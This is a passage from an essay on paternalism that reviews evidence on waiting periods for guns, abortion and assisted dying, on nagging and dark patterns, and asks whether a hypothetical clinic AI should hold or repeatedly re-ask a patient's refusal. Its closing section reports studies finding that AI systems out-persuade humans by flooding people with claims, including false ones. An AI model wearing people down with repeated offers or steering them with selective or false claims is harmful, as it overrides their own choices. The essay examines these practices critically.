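A hold is worth imposing only if waiting reveals mistakes that an immediate warning would have missed. Lawmakers have made people wait for guns, abortions and assisted dying, often because they expected a few days' thought to improve the decision. Researchers have measured some of the results.

Measuring whether waiting changes a decision is easier than measuring whether it improves one. If a woman goes home for three days and does not go ahead with her original choice, she may have corrected a mistake, but she may also have lost her nerve or been unable to pay for a second trip. We therefore need to know how many people did not go ahead and why, and how the delay affected those who did.

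### Guns

In American states with a handgun waiting period, buyers typically wait two to seven days to collect the gun. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014 to compare trends in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with trends elsewhere. They controlled for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption and other differences. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent, or 36 a year in an average state.

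States that choose to adopt a wait may differ from other states in ways nobody measured. Luca and colleagues therefore also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from 1994 to 1998. They again found a 17 percent fall in gun homicides, and homicides without guns did not change significantly.

Preventing homicide protects other people, so Mill's harm principle could justify the wait without appeal to the buyer's own good. The results on suicide are more relevant to paternalism, but they are weaker. Luca and colleagues estimated that gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent over the whole period, but the estimate was not robust when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some of their analyses also suggested that some people switched to other methods.

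Luca and colleagues counted deaths, not buyers who changed their minds. They suggest that during the wait a buyer's anger may pass or he may miss his chance to use the gun, and that someone with a short-lived motive may not try to buy one at all. A buyer whose anger passes may still collect the gun after the wait, which would then have prevented a killing without changing his decision to own a gun.

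The closest parallel at Ruth's clinic is someone who accepts the implant in a burst of enthusiasm, because a short wait would delay the operation until the enthusiasm had passed.

### Seventy-two hours in Utah

Research on abortion comes closer to measuring how many people change their minds. In 2012 Utah became the first American state to enforce a 72-hour wait, which began with an information visit that women had to attend in person. Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016), in *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, surveyed 500 women at this visit before they received the information. Interviewers reached 309 of them by telephone three weeks later. Of these women, 86 percent had had an abortion and 8 percent no longer wanted one. Most of the others had miscarried, had found they were not pregnant, or were still trying to get an abortion.

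People drew opposite conclusions from the 8 percent. KUER (2016), a Utah radio station, reported that Roberts thought the law imposed unnecessary restrictions on most women, because the vast majority had already decided. Gayle Ruzicka, president of the conservative Utah Eagle Forum, focused on the women who said they had changed their minds.

The first survey, which recorded the outcome each woman preferred and how sure she was, helps explain that 8 percent. Roberts and colleagues looked at 27 women: the 25 who no longer wanted an abortion, one who was still deciding, and one who had passed her clinic's time limit because of the wait. Eleven had preferred to have the baby from the start, nine had preferred an abortion but felt conflicted, and only seven had preferred an abortion and did not feel conflicted.

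If the 309 women had the same mix of views as everyone in the first survey, the 27 included about 3 percent of those who were sure they wanted an abortion, about 12 percent of those who wanted one but felt conflicted, and about 70 percent of those who already preferred to have the baby. So a few questions at the first visit would have identified most of the women who later did not go ahead.

The wait may not have changed even these women's minds. The study had no comparison group, and Roberts and colleagues note that 2 to 7 percent of women who come for an abortion do not have one even where there is little or no wait. Of the 34 women still pregnant at the second interview, 24 said they had changed their minds, but 16 said the cost of the procedure was a reason.

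Some may also have changed their minds because of something false. The first survey tested whether women believed common myths, such as that abortion causes breast cancer. Women who believed more of them were more likely to still be pregnant three weeks later, though this link disappeared in the fuller analysis. Ruth's cancer story is the same kind of mistake, and a week of thinking about it alone could make her more certain of it.

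The delay also lasted longer than the law required. Women who had an abortion waited eight days on average, most often because they could not get an earlier appointment. The extra visit cost them an average of $44, and 6 percent had to tell someone about the abortion to arrange the visit. When asked what was hardest about waiting, women most often said they wanted it to be over. But 6 percent of those who waited longer than 72 hours said they had wanted more time to think. A clinic can give these women more time without making everyone else wait.

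George Washington University's *Utah's 72-hour waiting period law increased burdens on women seeking abortions* reports that Jessica Sanders and colleagues used clinic records to see how many women returned after their counselling session. In the last year of Utah's 24-hour wait, 80 percent returned, and in the first year of the 72-hour wait, 77 percent did. The two extra days therefore made little difference to the return rate, and the records do not show whether the drop came from women who had reconsidered or women who could not get back.

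### Time to think, or a second trip

Some American states that require a waiting period before an abortion let women receive the required information by telephone or online, so they make only one trip. Other states require two trips. Women have time to reflect under both rules, so Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, used the difference in trips to separate the effects of reflection from those of inconvenience, comparing states as their laws changed after 1992.

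Waiting periods that required only one trip to the clinic had no substantial effect on abortions or births. Those that required two trips reduced the abortion rate by 8.9 percent and raised births by 1.5 percent. They also raised the number of second-trimester abortions by 19.1 percent, which means that many women who still had an abortion had it later.

If time to think were changing many minds, one-trip waits should have reduced abortions too. Myers also found that two-trip laws affected births most in counties far from a clinic and in counties with high poverty or unemployment. Distance from a clinic makes it harder for a woman to return, but there is no obvious reason why it should affect how well she reflects. Only the two-trip laws required women to attend counselling in person, which may be more persuasive, but that would not obviously explain why distance mattered.

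Myers also describes a study by Lindo and Pineda-Torres of the 48-hour wait, requiring two trips, that Tennessee introduced in 2015. The share of abortions that took place in the second trimester rose by 62 percent. The number of abortions may also have fallen, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell. The law's clearest effect was therefore to delay abortions.

The Netherlands used to require a five-day wait between a woman's first consultation and an abortion. *Tweede evaluatie Wet afbreking zwangerschap*, a 2020 evaluation of the country's abortion law by Ploem, Krol and colleagues, found that the fixed wait caused problems for some women, especially when it threatened to push them past another time limit. It also concluded that women and their doctors took enough time to think even without a legal minimum. This conclusion came partly from interviews and partly from an online survey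 that drew fewer responses than the researchers had hoped, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of outcomes with and without the wait.

Ploem and colleagues advised the health minister to reconsider the fixed five-day wait and to drop it if its benefits no longer outweighed its drawbacks. A bill in the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021) proposed that the woman and her doctor instead agree on how long she needs, and the Netherlands has since ended the five-day rule. A clinic could likewise ask Ruth whether she wants time to think and, if so, how much.

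### Waiting to die

Waiting is especially hard on someone who is suffering. Canada has dropped its ten-day wait for assisted dying when a person's death is foreseeable, and California has cut its wait from 15 days to 48 hours. But Canada still requires a 90-day assessment when death is not foreseeable.

In 2025 Tuscany became the first Italian region to pass a law on assisted dying, with a procedure that lasts 37 days. Blandi, Tolentino and colleagues (2025), in *Legislation on Medical Assistance in Dying (MAID)*, point out that patients are in extreme suffering during any time they are given to reflect. They still think a week could help people who are not close to death, if doctors use it to inform them and perhaps involve their families. This is a judgment about balancing reflection against suffering, and they give no figures for how many people reconsider.

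Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because a person who asks for help to die and never receives it may have changed her mind, died of her illness or become unable to confirm the request. Unless researchers separate these outcomes, they could count a death during the wait as a change of mind.

Blandi and colleagues also describe a pressure that may lead people to act sooner. Under the Tuscan law, the patient must be mentally capable and take the drug herself, so someone with a degenerative illness has to act before she loses either ability. A long wait probably adds to the pressure. If she expects to lose the use of her hands in spring and the procedure takes several weeks, she has to apply in winter, perhaps before she is sure.

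The same could happen at Ruth's clinic. If she knew that the AI held every removal request for a month, she might make one while still undecided, to start the wait.

### Adding a delay to other restrictions

Someone may defend a hold as gentler than pressure, and expect a clinic that can make Ruth wait to feel less need to restrict her in other ways. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested a similar idea with 2,702 Americans, who made rules for someone else playing a game. The player sees 25 boxes and earns $20 for each one she opens, but one box, chosen at random, wipes out all her winnings if she opens it. Every rule-maker could limit the number of boxes she opened. One group of rule-makers could also make her wait a day between learning how the game worked and deciding.

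In that group, 38.7 percent imposed the wait, but they did not loosen the limit in return: they allowed an average of 17.8 boxes, compared with 17.6 among those who imposed no wait. Among people who could only set a limit, 68 percent interfered with the player, compared with 78 percent who interfered in at least one way when they could also impose a wait. A clinic that gains the power to delay accepting refusals may likewise use it in addition to its other ways of influencing people.

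Grossmann also told some rule-makers that the player would have a day to think, regardless of what the rule-makers did. They set roughly the same limit as rule-makers whose player had to decide at once, so the extra thinking time did not gain the player more freedom.

The rule-makers predicted that a player who decided at once would open about 12.2 boxes, and that one who waited a day would open about 11.1. On average, they thought the right number was 9.6, so they expected waiting to bring players closer to it.

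This would probably not be an improvement. The average winnings from opening n boxes are 20 × n × (1 − n/25) dollars. They are highest, at $124.80, for 12 or 13 boxes, and fall to $123.20 for 11 and $120 for 10. The rule-makers expected waiting to make players very slightly worse off in money alone. A cautious player might reasonably give up a few dollars for a better chance of keeping something, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how she feels about risk.

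The experiment measured what the rule-makers expected and did, not whether a day's thought helped the players, only four of whom took part. Grossmann warns that people may make different rules for emotional decisions than for a calm game about money. The rule-makers also paid nothing for adding a restriction, and each had only a small chance of affecting a real player. A government might have to justify both rules to voters, but a clinic could add a hold almost as easily as the rule-makers did.

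### Interfering with people who know the facts

Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, quotes Mill's bridge passage and tests how much a person's knowledge protects her from interference. Students in Germany and the Netherlands could either let another person choose between a sure sum and a lottery, or impose one of the two. The lottery paid a euro more on average but paid nothing one time in five. In an experiment with 600 students, 22 percent interfered when the other person did not know the odds, and about 8 percent when she did.

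In an earlier experiment with 300 students, the person choosing first saw a varying number of sample results from the lottery. Students generally interfered less when the person had seen more results. Most also preferred giving information to taking over the choice. When the larger experiment let students reveal the odds, about four in five did so. Of the 290 students who could also impose an option at that point, only 28 did.

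Most of the students behaved much as Mill recommended, but the few who interfered did not rely only on what the other person wanted. When students did not know her preference, those who preferred the sure sum were about 26 percentage points more likely to impose it than those who preferred the lottery. When Grossmann told them which option the other person would have chosen with full information, they took this into account, but the results did not show that it mattered more to them than their own preference.

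Students who interfered also leaned towards safety. They imposed the sure sum 80 percent of the time when they and the other person both preferred it, but imposed the lottery only 52 percent of the time when both preferred the lottery. This is a problem for Mill's justification for seizing the walker at the bridge, which depends on acting on the walker's desires and not the passer-by's.

Some students may have withheld the odds from the other person to have an excuse for interfering. Grossmann estimates that about 3.3 percent did, or roughly ten of the 290. The estimate comes from an exploratory analysis, and students were no more likely to withhold the odds when they could interfere than when they could not. In the same analysis, students were 13 percentage points less likely to reveal the odds if they expected ignorance to make the person more likely to choose the option the student preferred.

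The staff at Ruth's clinic face the same temptation. The clinic loses a customer because of her false belief about cancer, and gains one because of her neighbour's exaggerated hopes for the implant. If the staff behaved like these students, they would be a little less eager to correct the neighbour than to correct Ruth.

### What carries over to a refusal

The waiting laws delay only requests, never refusals, so they are more like a delay to Ruth's request for removal than a delay to her first refusal. A woman waiting for an abortion stays pregnant and a patient waiting for an assisted death keeps suffering, just as the drug keeps working in Ruth while she waits. The evidence that fixed waits grow longer in practice and can close off options therefore applies fairly directly to removal.

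The evidence that waiting helps applies less well to Ruth. Waiting periods for guns probably save lives by keeping a weapon from someone in a dangerous mood, but a hold on Ruth's refusal would keep nothing dangerous from her. The abortion studies suggest that time alone changes few minds that are already made up. But the women in those studies had usually thought about the decision before the wait began, whereas Ruth may be hearing about the implant for the first time. A night to think might therefore help her more than three days helped women in Utah.

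In Utah, the women who did not go ahead with an abortion were mostly those who had initially felt conflicted or preferred to have the baby. That supports asking Ruth how sure she is and offering her time if she is unsure, but not delaying her refusal if she says she is sure. Grossmann notes that a mandatory wait only partly fits Feinberg's idea of soft paternalism, because it also delays people who have already thought carefully.

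Consumer law often gives people a second chance without delaying anyone. Grossmann explains that some cooling-off rules let a buyer undo a large purchase or a contract. Ruth would have a similar second chance if the AI honored her refusal at once and left the offer open. The rule-makers in Grossmann's game expected this arrangement to work about as well as a compulsory delay. They predicted that a player who could choose at once and revise the next day would open 10.9 boxes, fewer than the 11.1 they predicted after a compulsory delay.

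### A direct test

To find out whether waiting before acting on a refusal leads to better decisions, researchers would have to try it with real refusals. Ruth's implant is imaginary, so they would need to start with an existing enhancement, such as a brain-stimulation headset. Before offering it, they would ask people to agree to a study of how a clinic should handle their answers, and to write down what they hoped to gain or avoid.

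Everyone who refused would first receive the same correction of any factual mistake. The researchers would then honor a random half of the refusals at once and hold the rest for a week. Both groups would receive the same number of messages and could accept the offer at any time, so only the hold would differ. The researchers would do the same with people who accepted, because a wait might reveal more mistakes among them. The researchers could also include requests to stop using the device if they let people stop at once and used the week only to ask why.

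After a month and again after a year, the researchers would count how many people had changed their answer and ask them why. An assessor who did not know each person's group would judge whether those people had learned a relevant fact or noticed that their first answer conflicted with the aims they had written down. Either would be some evidence that the hold had improved their decision. The researchers would also ask everyone, including those who had kept their first answer, what they had lost by waiting.

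The study might have to be very large. In the earlier invented example, an immediate warning catches most of the mistakes, and the hold then corrects only one refusal in 200. If 1 percent of people would change their minds within a month anyway, the hold would raise this to 1.5 percent. The researchers would need about 7,700 refusals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If the hold raised the figure to 3 percent, they would need about 770 in each group.

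Even a large study would probably understate the harm of holding people's answers, because those who strongly dislike it would be the least likely to join. A clinic that held every refusal would affect them too.

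## When asking again informs and when it wears people down

A clinic can honor each of Ruth's refusals immediately and still write to her every month to ask again. Nothing happens to her body in the meantime, and she can dismiss each message in a few seconds. But if the messages keep coming, she may eventually say yes without wanting the implant any more than she did at first.

### Confirming, reporting and repeating

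After Ruth refuses, the AI might check that it understood her by saying, "You don't want the implant. Have I got that right?" A year later, it might give her new information by writing that the drug now comes as a monthly injection, and ask whether this changes her answer. It is re-asking only if it has nothing to add and asks whether she would like the implant after all.

Mill's bridge example supports checking that a warning was understood and reporting new facts much better than it supports repeating the warning. Suppose the passer-by has time to shout that the planks are rotten, and the walker waves and keeps going. He may not have heard, so it is reasonable to shout again and check that he understood. If a plank then falls into the river ahead of him, the passer-by has a new fact to report. But once the walker has called back that he knows about the planks, repeating the warning can't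 inform him. Mill might have accepted some repetition, since he allowed people to press advice on someone who hadn't asked for it, but that permission comes from his remarks on advice, not from the bridge example.

The man on Mill's bridge will be across it or in the river within a minute, but Ruth may live another thirty years, and a clinic could find something new to tell her every month. A new fact should therefore justify asking her again only if it bears on her reason for refusing. If she refused because she dreads surgery, she would probably want to hear about the injection. If she refused because she does not want the extra years, the injection is irrelevant to her, and a message about it is only a pretext for repeating the offer.

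### Patients who change their answer

Doctors often return to a question that a reluctant patient has already answered. *Paternalistic persuasion* draws on about 200 filmed consultations at a Norwegian hospital, ten of them with patients who were reluctant to follow the doctor's advice.

In one case, a woman with bowel cancer had to choose between two equally effective drugs. She turned down the one her doctor favoured because an earlier doctor had told her it could cause incapacitating numbness in the arms and legs. Her doctor explained that starting gradually could prevent severe numbness, and that the other drug could cause serious diarrhoea. The woman then accepted the drug she had turned down, saying that it now felt like the best choice and that this doctor had told her more than the last one.

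In another, a man awaiting a kidney-stone operation wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block and did not want to be awake. His doctor offered sedatives and pain relief before the injection, but he still wanted the general anaesthetic. She examined him, said his lungs sounded fine and suggested trying the spinal block. When he asked about the general anaesthetic again, she said it would stop him breathing, which was "actually scary in itself". He hesitantly agreed to the spinal block.

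*Paternalistic persuasion* describes the woman as convinced and the man as persuaded. Both doctors gave reasons and both patients eventually consented, but the woman came to prefer the treatment, while the man still did not want what he had agreed to. He may have consented because giving in was easier or because he wished to please his doctor. The paper concedes that many patients stay ambivalent, and suggests looking at how much doubt is left.

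If Ruth says yes to a second question, the AI could use the same test by asking her what changed. If she says she had not known about the injection, she has learned something. If she says she may as well, since the clinic keeps asking, the AI should not book anything.

Studies of vaccination give some idea of how often people change their answer when pressed. For *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions* (2013), Opel and colleagues filmed 111 conversations between American clinicians and parents. When parents resisted, half of the clinicians stuck to their original recommendation, and 47 percent of the parents they pressed then accepted. Some of these clinicians did little more than tell the parent that the child really needed the shots, so the 47 percent probably includes both parents who learned something and parents who gave in.

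*Healthcare Provider's Perceived Self-Efficacy in HPV Vaccination Hesitancy Counseling* surveyed American health workers about the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. Only 7 percent of the people approached completed the survey. Of the 548 health workers who answered the relevant question, 54 percent said that hesitant parents very often or always accepted the vaccine after a first counselling session. Among workers who felt very confident in their counselling, 62 percent reported this, compared with 35 percent of the rest. Confident counsellors may explain the vaccine better, but they may also press harder or remember their successes more easily.

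*Reasons for Receiving or Not Receiving HPV Vaccination in Primary Schoolgirls*, a study in Tanzania, is more useful here. Most of the adults and pupils who had not accepted the vaccine at first said they would have accepted another opportunity. Nobody had yet made them a second offer, so repetition cannot have worn them down. But saying yes to an imagined offer is easier than turning up for an injection, and the researchers could not separate girls who stayed away from school to avoid the vaccine from girls who were absent for other reasons.

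People who decline also differ in how firmly they have decided. *I Thought It Was Better to Be Safe Than Sorry*, a study of Australian students with intellectual disability or autism, distinguishes parents who oppose vaccination and are unlikely to change their minds from hesitant parents who need information that fits their own concerns. Sending the same leaflet twice would help neither group, because it would not change the first group's minds or answer the second group's particular worries.

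Doctors who recommend vaccines also have reasons to persist that Ruth's clinic lacks. A vaccine can protect other people, and the patient is often a child whose parents decide for her. Ruth is an adult, and she puts nobody else at risk by aging at the normal rate.

### How nagging works

Designers of websites and apps call it nagging when an offer is repeated until the user gives way. *Keeping Consumers in the Dark* (Hung 2021) defines nagging as repeated interruption of what a user is trying to do, and counts it among the "dark patterns", designs that push people into things they would not otherwise have done. Google Maps, for example, asked users who had switched off location services to switch them on, and if they declined, it asked again the next time they opened the app. Nagging works by persistence and, Hung stresses, need not deceive anyone. This makes it awkward for American regulators,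 whose cases against dark patterns have mostly concerned misleading practices.

*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that included repeated prompts to buy. British volunteers reviewed a website for an investment product. When they thought the study was over, a pop-up invited them to buy the product. Of the 443 people who saw a plain choice between accepting and rejecting, 49 percent accepted. Another 439 saw two screens in succession that let them accept or ask for more information but had no button for declining. Of these, 61 percent accepted. The experiment can't show how much of the increase came from repetition and how much from the missing button.

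Everyone who accepted then reached an ordinary payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. Only 7.9 percent of the first group and 9.6 percent of the second chose an amount, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zac and colleagues conclude that an extra step like this weakens dark patterns. That is encouraging for a clinic that talks to patients before operating, but the numbers are small, with only about 35 people in the first group and 42 in the second choosing an amount. In both groups, roughly a sixth of those who had accepted chose an amount. Most people stopped at the payment page, but those whom the repeated screens had pushed into accepting were not noticeably more likely to stop there than the others.

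Researchers used a mock streaming service to test what happens when people are asked again after declining. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how more than 1,700 Americans signed up and made six choices about their privacy. Some were then repeatedly prompted to reconsider the choices that had protected it. The researchers told half the participants to choose the most private settings they could, whatever they would normally do. University of Chicago Department of Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive* reports that this goal gave people some protection, but that some of the manipulative designs still worked on them. When the designs worked, these participants failed to stick to the goal the researchers had set, and can hardly have discovered a new preference.

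Repeated asking can produce a mistaken yes even from someone it has not worn down. Suppose Ruth's settled answer is no, but on any given day she has a 5 percent chance of saying yes, perhaps because she has just come home from a funeral. If the clinic asks her every year from the age of fifty-five until it stops fitting implants at seventy, it asks fifteen times. If her moods on those occasions are independent, the chance that she says yes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 percent. One yes is enough, because the clinic asks again only if she refuses.

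If she had to say yes again a week later, before anyone booked the operation, that figure would fall to about 4 percent. The true figure would be higher, since a bad mood can last longer than a week, but the second yes would still prevent many of the mistakes that repeated asking causes.

A clinic could also test whether its messages inform people. Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, suggest that dark patterns spread because companies show different designs to different users and keep the most profitable. They also suggest that similar tests could identify which designs ought to be illegal. Ruth's clinic could split the people who refused the implant into two equal groups, tell one about the injection, and send the other an equally friendly message that only repeats the offer. If both groups accept equally often, the news about the injection is not what changes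 their minds.

### How soon the law lets a company ask again

Lawmakers have set some limits on second requests, though the best-known ones concern personal data, not the body. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business must wait at least 12 months before it asks someone who has opted out of the sale or sharing of her personal information to allow it again. The state's regulations make an exception if she tries to use a product that requires the sale of her data, in which case the business may tell her so and explain how to opt back in. This is closer to a warning than to a repeated offer, because she learns about a consequence of her refusal when it matters to her.

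Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. The European Commission may issue guidelines on several practices named in the article, including repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups. The Act sets no waiting period before a platform may ask again. Article 25 does not apply to practices that EU data-protection law or the directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, so it covers fewer repeated requests than it may seem to.

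In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, if someone refuses to let a company store or read personal data on her device, the company would have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. The proposal is not binding unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it.

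Under the proposal, a company that gets a yes could not ask again for as long as it may lawfully rely on that consent, while a company that gets a no could ask again after six months. This makes sense for a company that wants to avoid annoying people who have agreed, but it has the same weakness as the clinic that stops asking only when Ruth accepts. With a six-month gap, the clinic could make the same offer thirty times before she turned seventy, and in the invented example the chance of a mistaken yes would rise to 79 percent. An interval limits how often a company may ask, but doesn't require it to have anything new to say. California's exception is closer to what the bridge argument supports.

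### When a warning is complete

An AI that may warn but not nag needs to know when it has said enough. Surveys about longer life suggest that one sentence is sometimes enough. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and 56 percent said no while 38 percent said yes. Donner and colleagues asked a similar question for *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016) but promised people mental and physical health, and a large majority wanted to reach 120 or beyond.

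The surveys used different samples and wording, so the gap between them does not measure how many people had made a mistake. But it fits the idea that people who hear "live to 120" may imagine forty more years in a nursing home. Some writers on ageing call this mistake the Tithonus error, after the man in Greek myth who received eternal life without eternal youth.

Ruth may be imagining ten. If she says so, the AI can tell her that people in the trials spent most of their extra years in good health. It must not promise more than that, because some of those years were not healthy and the trials report only averages. Donner and colleagues could guarantee health because their question was hypothetical, and even then some people did not want the extra years. If Ruth hears the correction and gives the same answer, the warning is complete, and an AI that kept describing healthy ninety-year-olds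 would be promoting the enhancement.

Ruth need not understand everything about the drug. *Scaffolding informed consent* (Wilkinson and Levy, 2024) describes experiments in which people felt sure they knew how zips and flush toilets worked until someone asked them to explain. Wilkinson and Levy prefer the explanation given by the psychologist who ran the experiments, that we treat much of what we rely on others to know as our own knowledge, which is kinder than the usual conclusion that people are overconfident. If the AI kept warning Ruth until she could explain how the drug slows ageing, it would never finish, and nobody who accepted the implant would meet that standard either. She only needs to know the facts her answer depends on and be able to ask someone she trusts about the rest.

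### What nobody can know beforehand

No warning can convey what some consequences would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain choices lead to experiences that a person cannot imagine in advance and that change what she cares about. In her best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that their new life is wonderful and that no human could understand why. The person deciding can't tell how good that life would be for her, and her friends may be so enthusiastic only because becoming vampires changed their tastes. Paul thinks having a first child is a choice of this kind, and so is getting a cochlear implant for someone who has never heard.

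Paul was writing about how to choose rationally, not when to accept a refusal, but a supporter of long holds could use her argument. Ruth does not know what it is like to be healthy at ninety-five. If she can find out only by accepting the implant, and the clinic may hold her refusal until she knows, the hold will last as long as she refuses.

Mill's bridge example suggests that a warning doesn't have to convey what the danger feels like. The man crossing the bridge may never have come close to drowning, and nobody on the bank can tell him what it is like. Mill still thought a warning was enough for someone who might fall.

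Ruth also has no experience of either option. She has never been eighty and frail, and growing old without the implant may change what she cares about as much as living longer with it. Her neighbour, who accepted the implant, knows no more about being ninety-five than she does. If missing experience were a reason to delay acting on her refusal, it would be an equally good reason to delay acting on his acceptance.

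Paul proposes that people facing such a choice ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life would be like, including the preferences it would give them. Ruth can answer this today. If she says she does not want to find out, no forecast of her happiness at ninety-five shows she is mistaken. Some of Paul's critics think she underrates what we can learn from people who have already made the choice. If they are right, the AI can put Ruth in touch with people who have had the implant for years. Such conversations may improve the warning, but they also weaken the case for a hold, because the AI can arrange one in an afternoon and Ruth is free to turn it down.

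The clinic might instead offer Ruth a reversible trial. For a drug that slows ageing, this would teach her very little, because three months on it would feel much like three months without it, and the years she cannot imagine would still be decades away. A trial of the implant that improves reasoning would be more informative, since she might notice a difference within days. The clinic could switch the implant off on an agreed date, wait a week, and only then ask whether she wanted it back. She would then decide while remembering the trial but no longer under the implant's influence.

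A trial answers part of Paul's worry when the enhancement works quickly and has no lasting effects. But a trial is itself an intervention that Ruth may refuse, just as Ms B could refuse rehabilitation without trying it. The AI may offer the trial once, as a new option, but it may not put off accepting Ruth's refusal until she agrees to take part.

### People who would now say yes

If the clinic never contacts Ruth again, her refusal may stand after she has changed her mind. She might refuse at fifty-five because she expects to outlive her friends, but at sixty-four be raising a grandchild who will need her for another twenty years. She may not go back to the clinic because she assumes the offer has lapsed or feels foolish about asking.

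Mobile phones provide some evidence of how quickly an answer can go out of date. Android once asked people to approve all of an app's permissions when they installed it. Later, it asked the first time an app requested a permission and reused that answer from then on. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) found that relying on the first answer violated people's privacy about one time in seven, because their decisions depended on more than the app and the permission it requested. For example, someone might share her location with a map app while driving but not want it to track her at home.

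This is a reason not to apply one answer to every situation, but it does not particularly favour asking people who refused. In the same study, people denied 60 percent of requests on average, and the researchers worried about errors in which an app got something its user would by then have refused. The clinic should therefore be at least as willing to ask people with implants whether they still want them as to ask people who refused whether they have changed their minds.

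The Tanzanian researchers suggested several ways to reach people who change their minds. Health workers could visit a school several times a year to offer the first dose. They could also let families know beforehand that it is acceptable to reverse a refusal, and encourage girls to tell a teacher or health worker if they or their parents reconsidered. The last two would suit Ruth's clinic, because they make it easier for her to come back without making her answer the same question again.

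Hung proposes giving users a "do not nag" setting, modelled on the American register of people who do not want telemarketing calls. Evidence from cookie notices suggests that a standing choice can help. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, estimate that people would be better off making one choice for their whole browser than answering on every website, mainly because it would save them time. Their analysis also favours notices that treat inaction as acceptance, but a clinic cannot do this, because someone who ignores a message about surgery has not agreed to an operation.

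When Ruth refuses, the AI could ask her once whether she wants to hear from the clinic again. She might choose a letter every year, a message only if something relevant to her reason changes, a single reminder before her seventieth birthday, or nothing at all. Wilkinson and Levy argue that even very personal decisions, such as whether to end a pregnancy, need protection only from influence the person does not want. Setting the schedule herself lets Ruth get plenty of advice if she likes it, or avoid having to keep defending her answer if she has made up her mind.

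If she skips the question, the clinic has to choose for her. A single reminder shortly before she turns seventy seems reasonable. By then she may have forgotten a deadline she first heard about fifteen years earlier, and one letter can hardly wear her down. If she chose "nothing at all", the clinic should not send even that letter. Some people who make this choice will miss an implant they would have wanted at sixty-nine, but they will have known about the deadline when they chose, and they can ask for the implant at any time before it.

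The schedule has to bind everyone who speaks for the clinic. Otherwise a nurse could call a patient the week after the AI promised to leave them alone. In 2015 LinkedIn agreed to pay $13 million to settle a lawsuit by users who had let it email invitations to their contacts. Hung recounts that the users did not know LinkedIn would send each contact up to two reminders, and that the contacts had virtually no way to stop the reminders.

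Ruth's choice covers only offers, however. Suppose she has the implant, declines a newer model and asks to hear no more about it. If the clinic then discovers that the battery in her implant may leak, it should tell her the same day. It should mention the newer model only if replacing her implant is one way to fix the fault.

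## Whether it matters that an AI is the one who pauses or asks

Most of the objections would also apply to a nurse who held Ruth's refusal for a week or wrote to her every month. But an AI can answer her at any hour, in almost any language, and for as long as she keeps reading. These abilities make a hold harder to justify, and they also give the AI ways of changing Ruth's mind that few nurses have.

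### There is nearly always time to warn

An AI that can reply within a second, in another language if necessary, will hardly ever meet Mill's condition that there is no time to warn the person.

An AI's pause may sometimes come close to Mill's bridge case. Suppose Ruth is driving when she tells the AI to switch off the implant that supplies her drug, and stopping the drug abruptly makes people faint. The AI should tell her this and wait for her reply before switching it off. The delay lasts only as long as the warning takes, and Ruth almost certainly does not want to faint at the wheel. The danger to other drivers is a second reason to wait. If she parks and repeats the request, the AI should carry it out.

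The AI's speed does not help Ruth take in what it tells her, though. She reads its messages no faster than she would read a nurse's, and it can send her far more of them.

### When a warning presses harder than a wait

Telling someone a fact seems to interfere with her less than making her wait. That may be false if the adviser is persuasive enough.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked volunteers how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and then asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen their topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI systems moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The volunteers most like Ruth were those who began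 by opposing the policy. Of these, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by less than 7 pence.

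Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

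*Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI can change people's beliefs by giving them facts, even when it is not trying to persuade them. This is awkward for the strict position, which lets the AI state facts as a gentle alternative to force. In one version of the experiment, the AI had no instruction to change anyone's mind and gave people facts and counterarguments relevant to a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 11.6 points on average, about as much as when the AI set out to persuade them. Only an AI that had to persuade without evidence did markedly worse. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably protect them.

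Perhaps nobody should mind if an AI changes people's minds mainly by giving them facts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If Ruth drops the cancer story because she has read the trial results, the AI has persuaded her in Simon's sense. But if it then gives her thirty-seven true statements in favour of the implant, she can inspect each one and still not notice which facts it left out.

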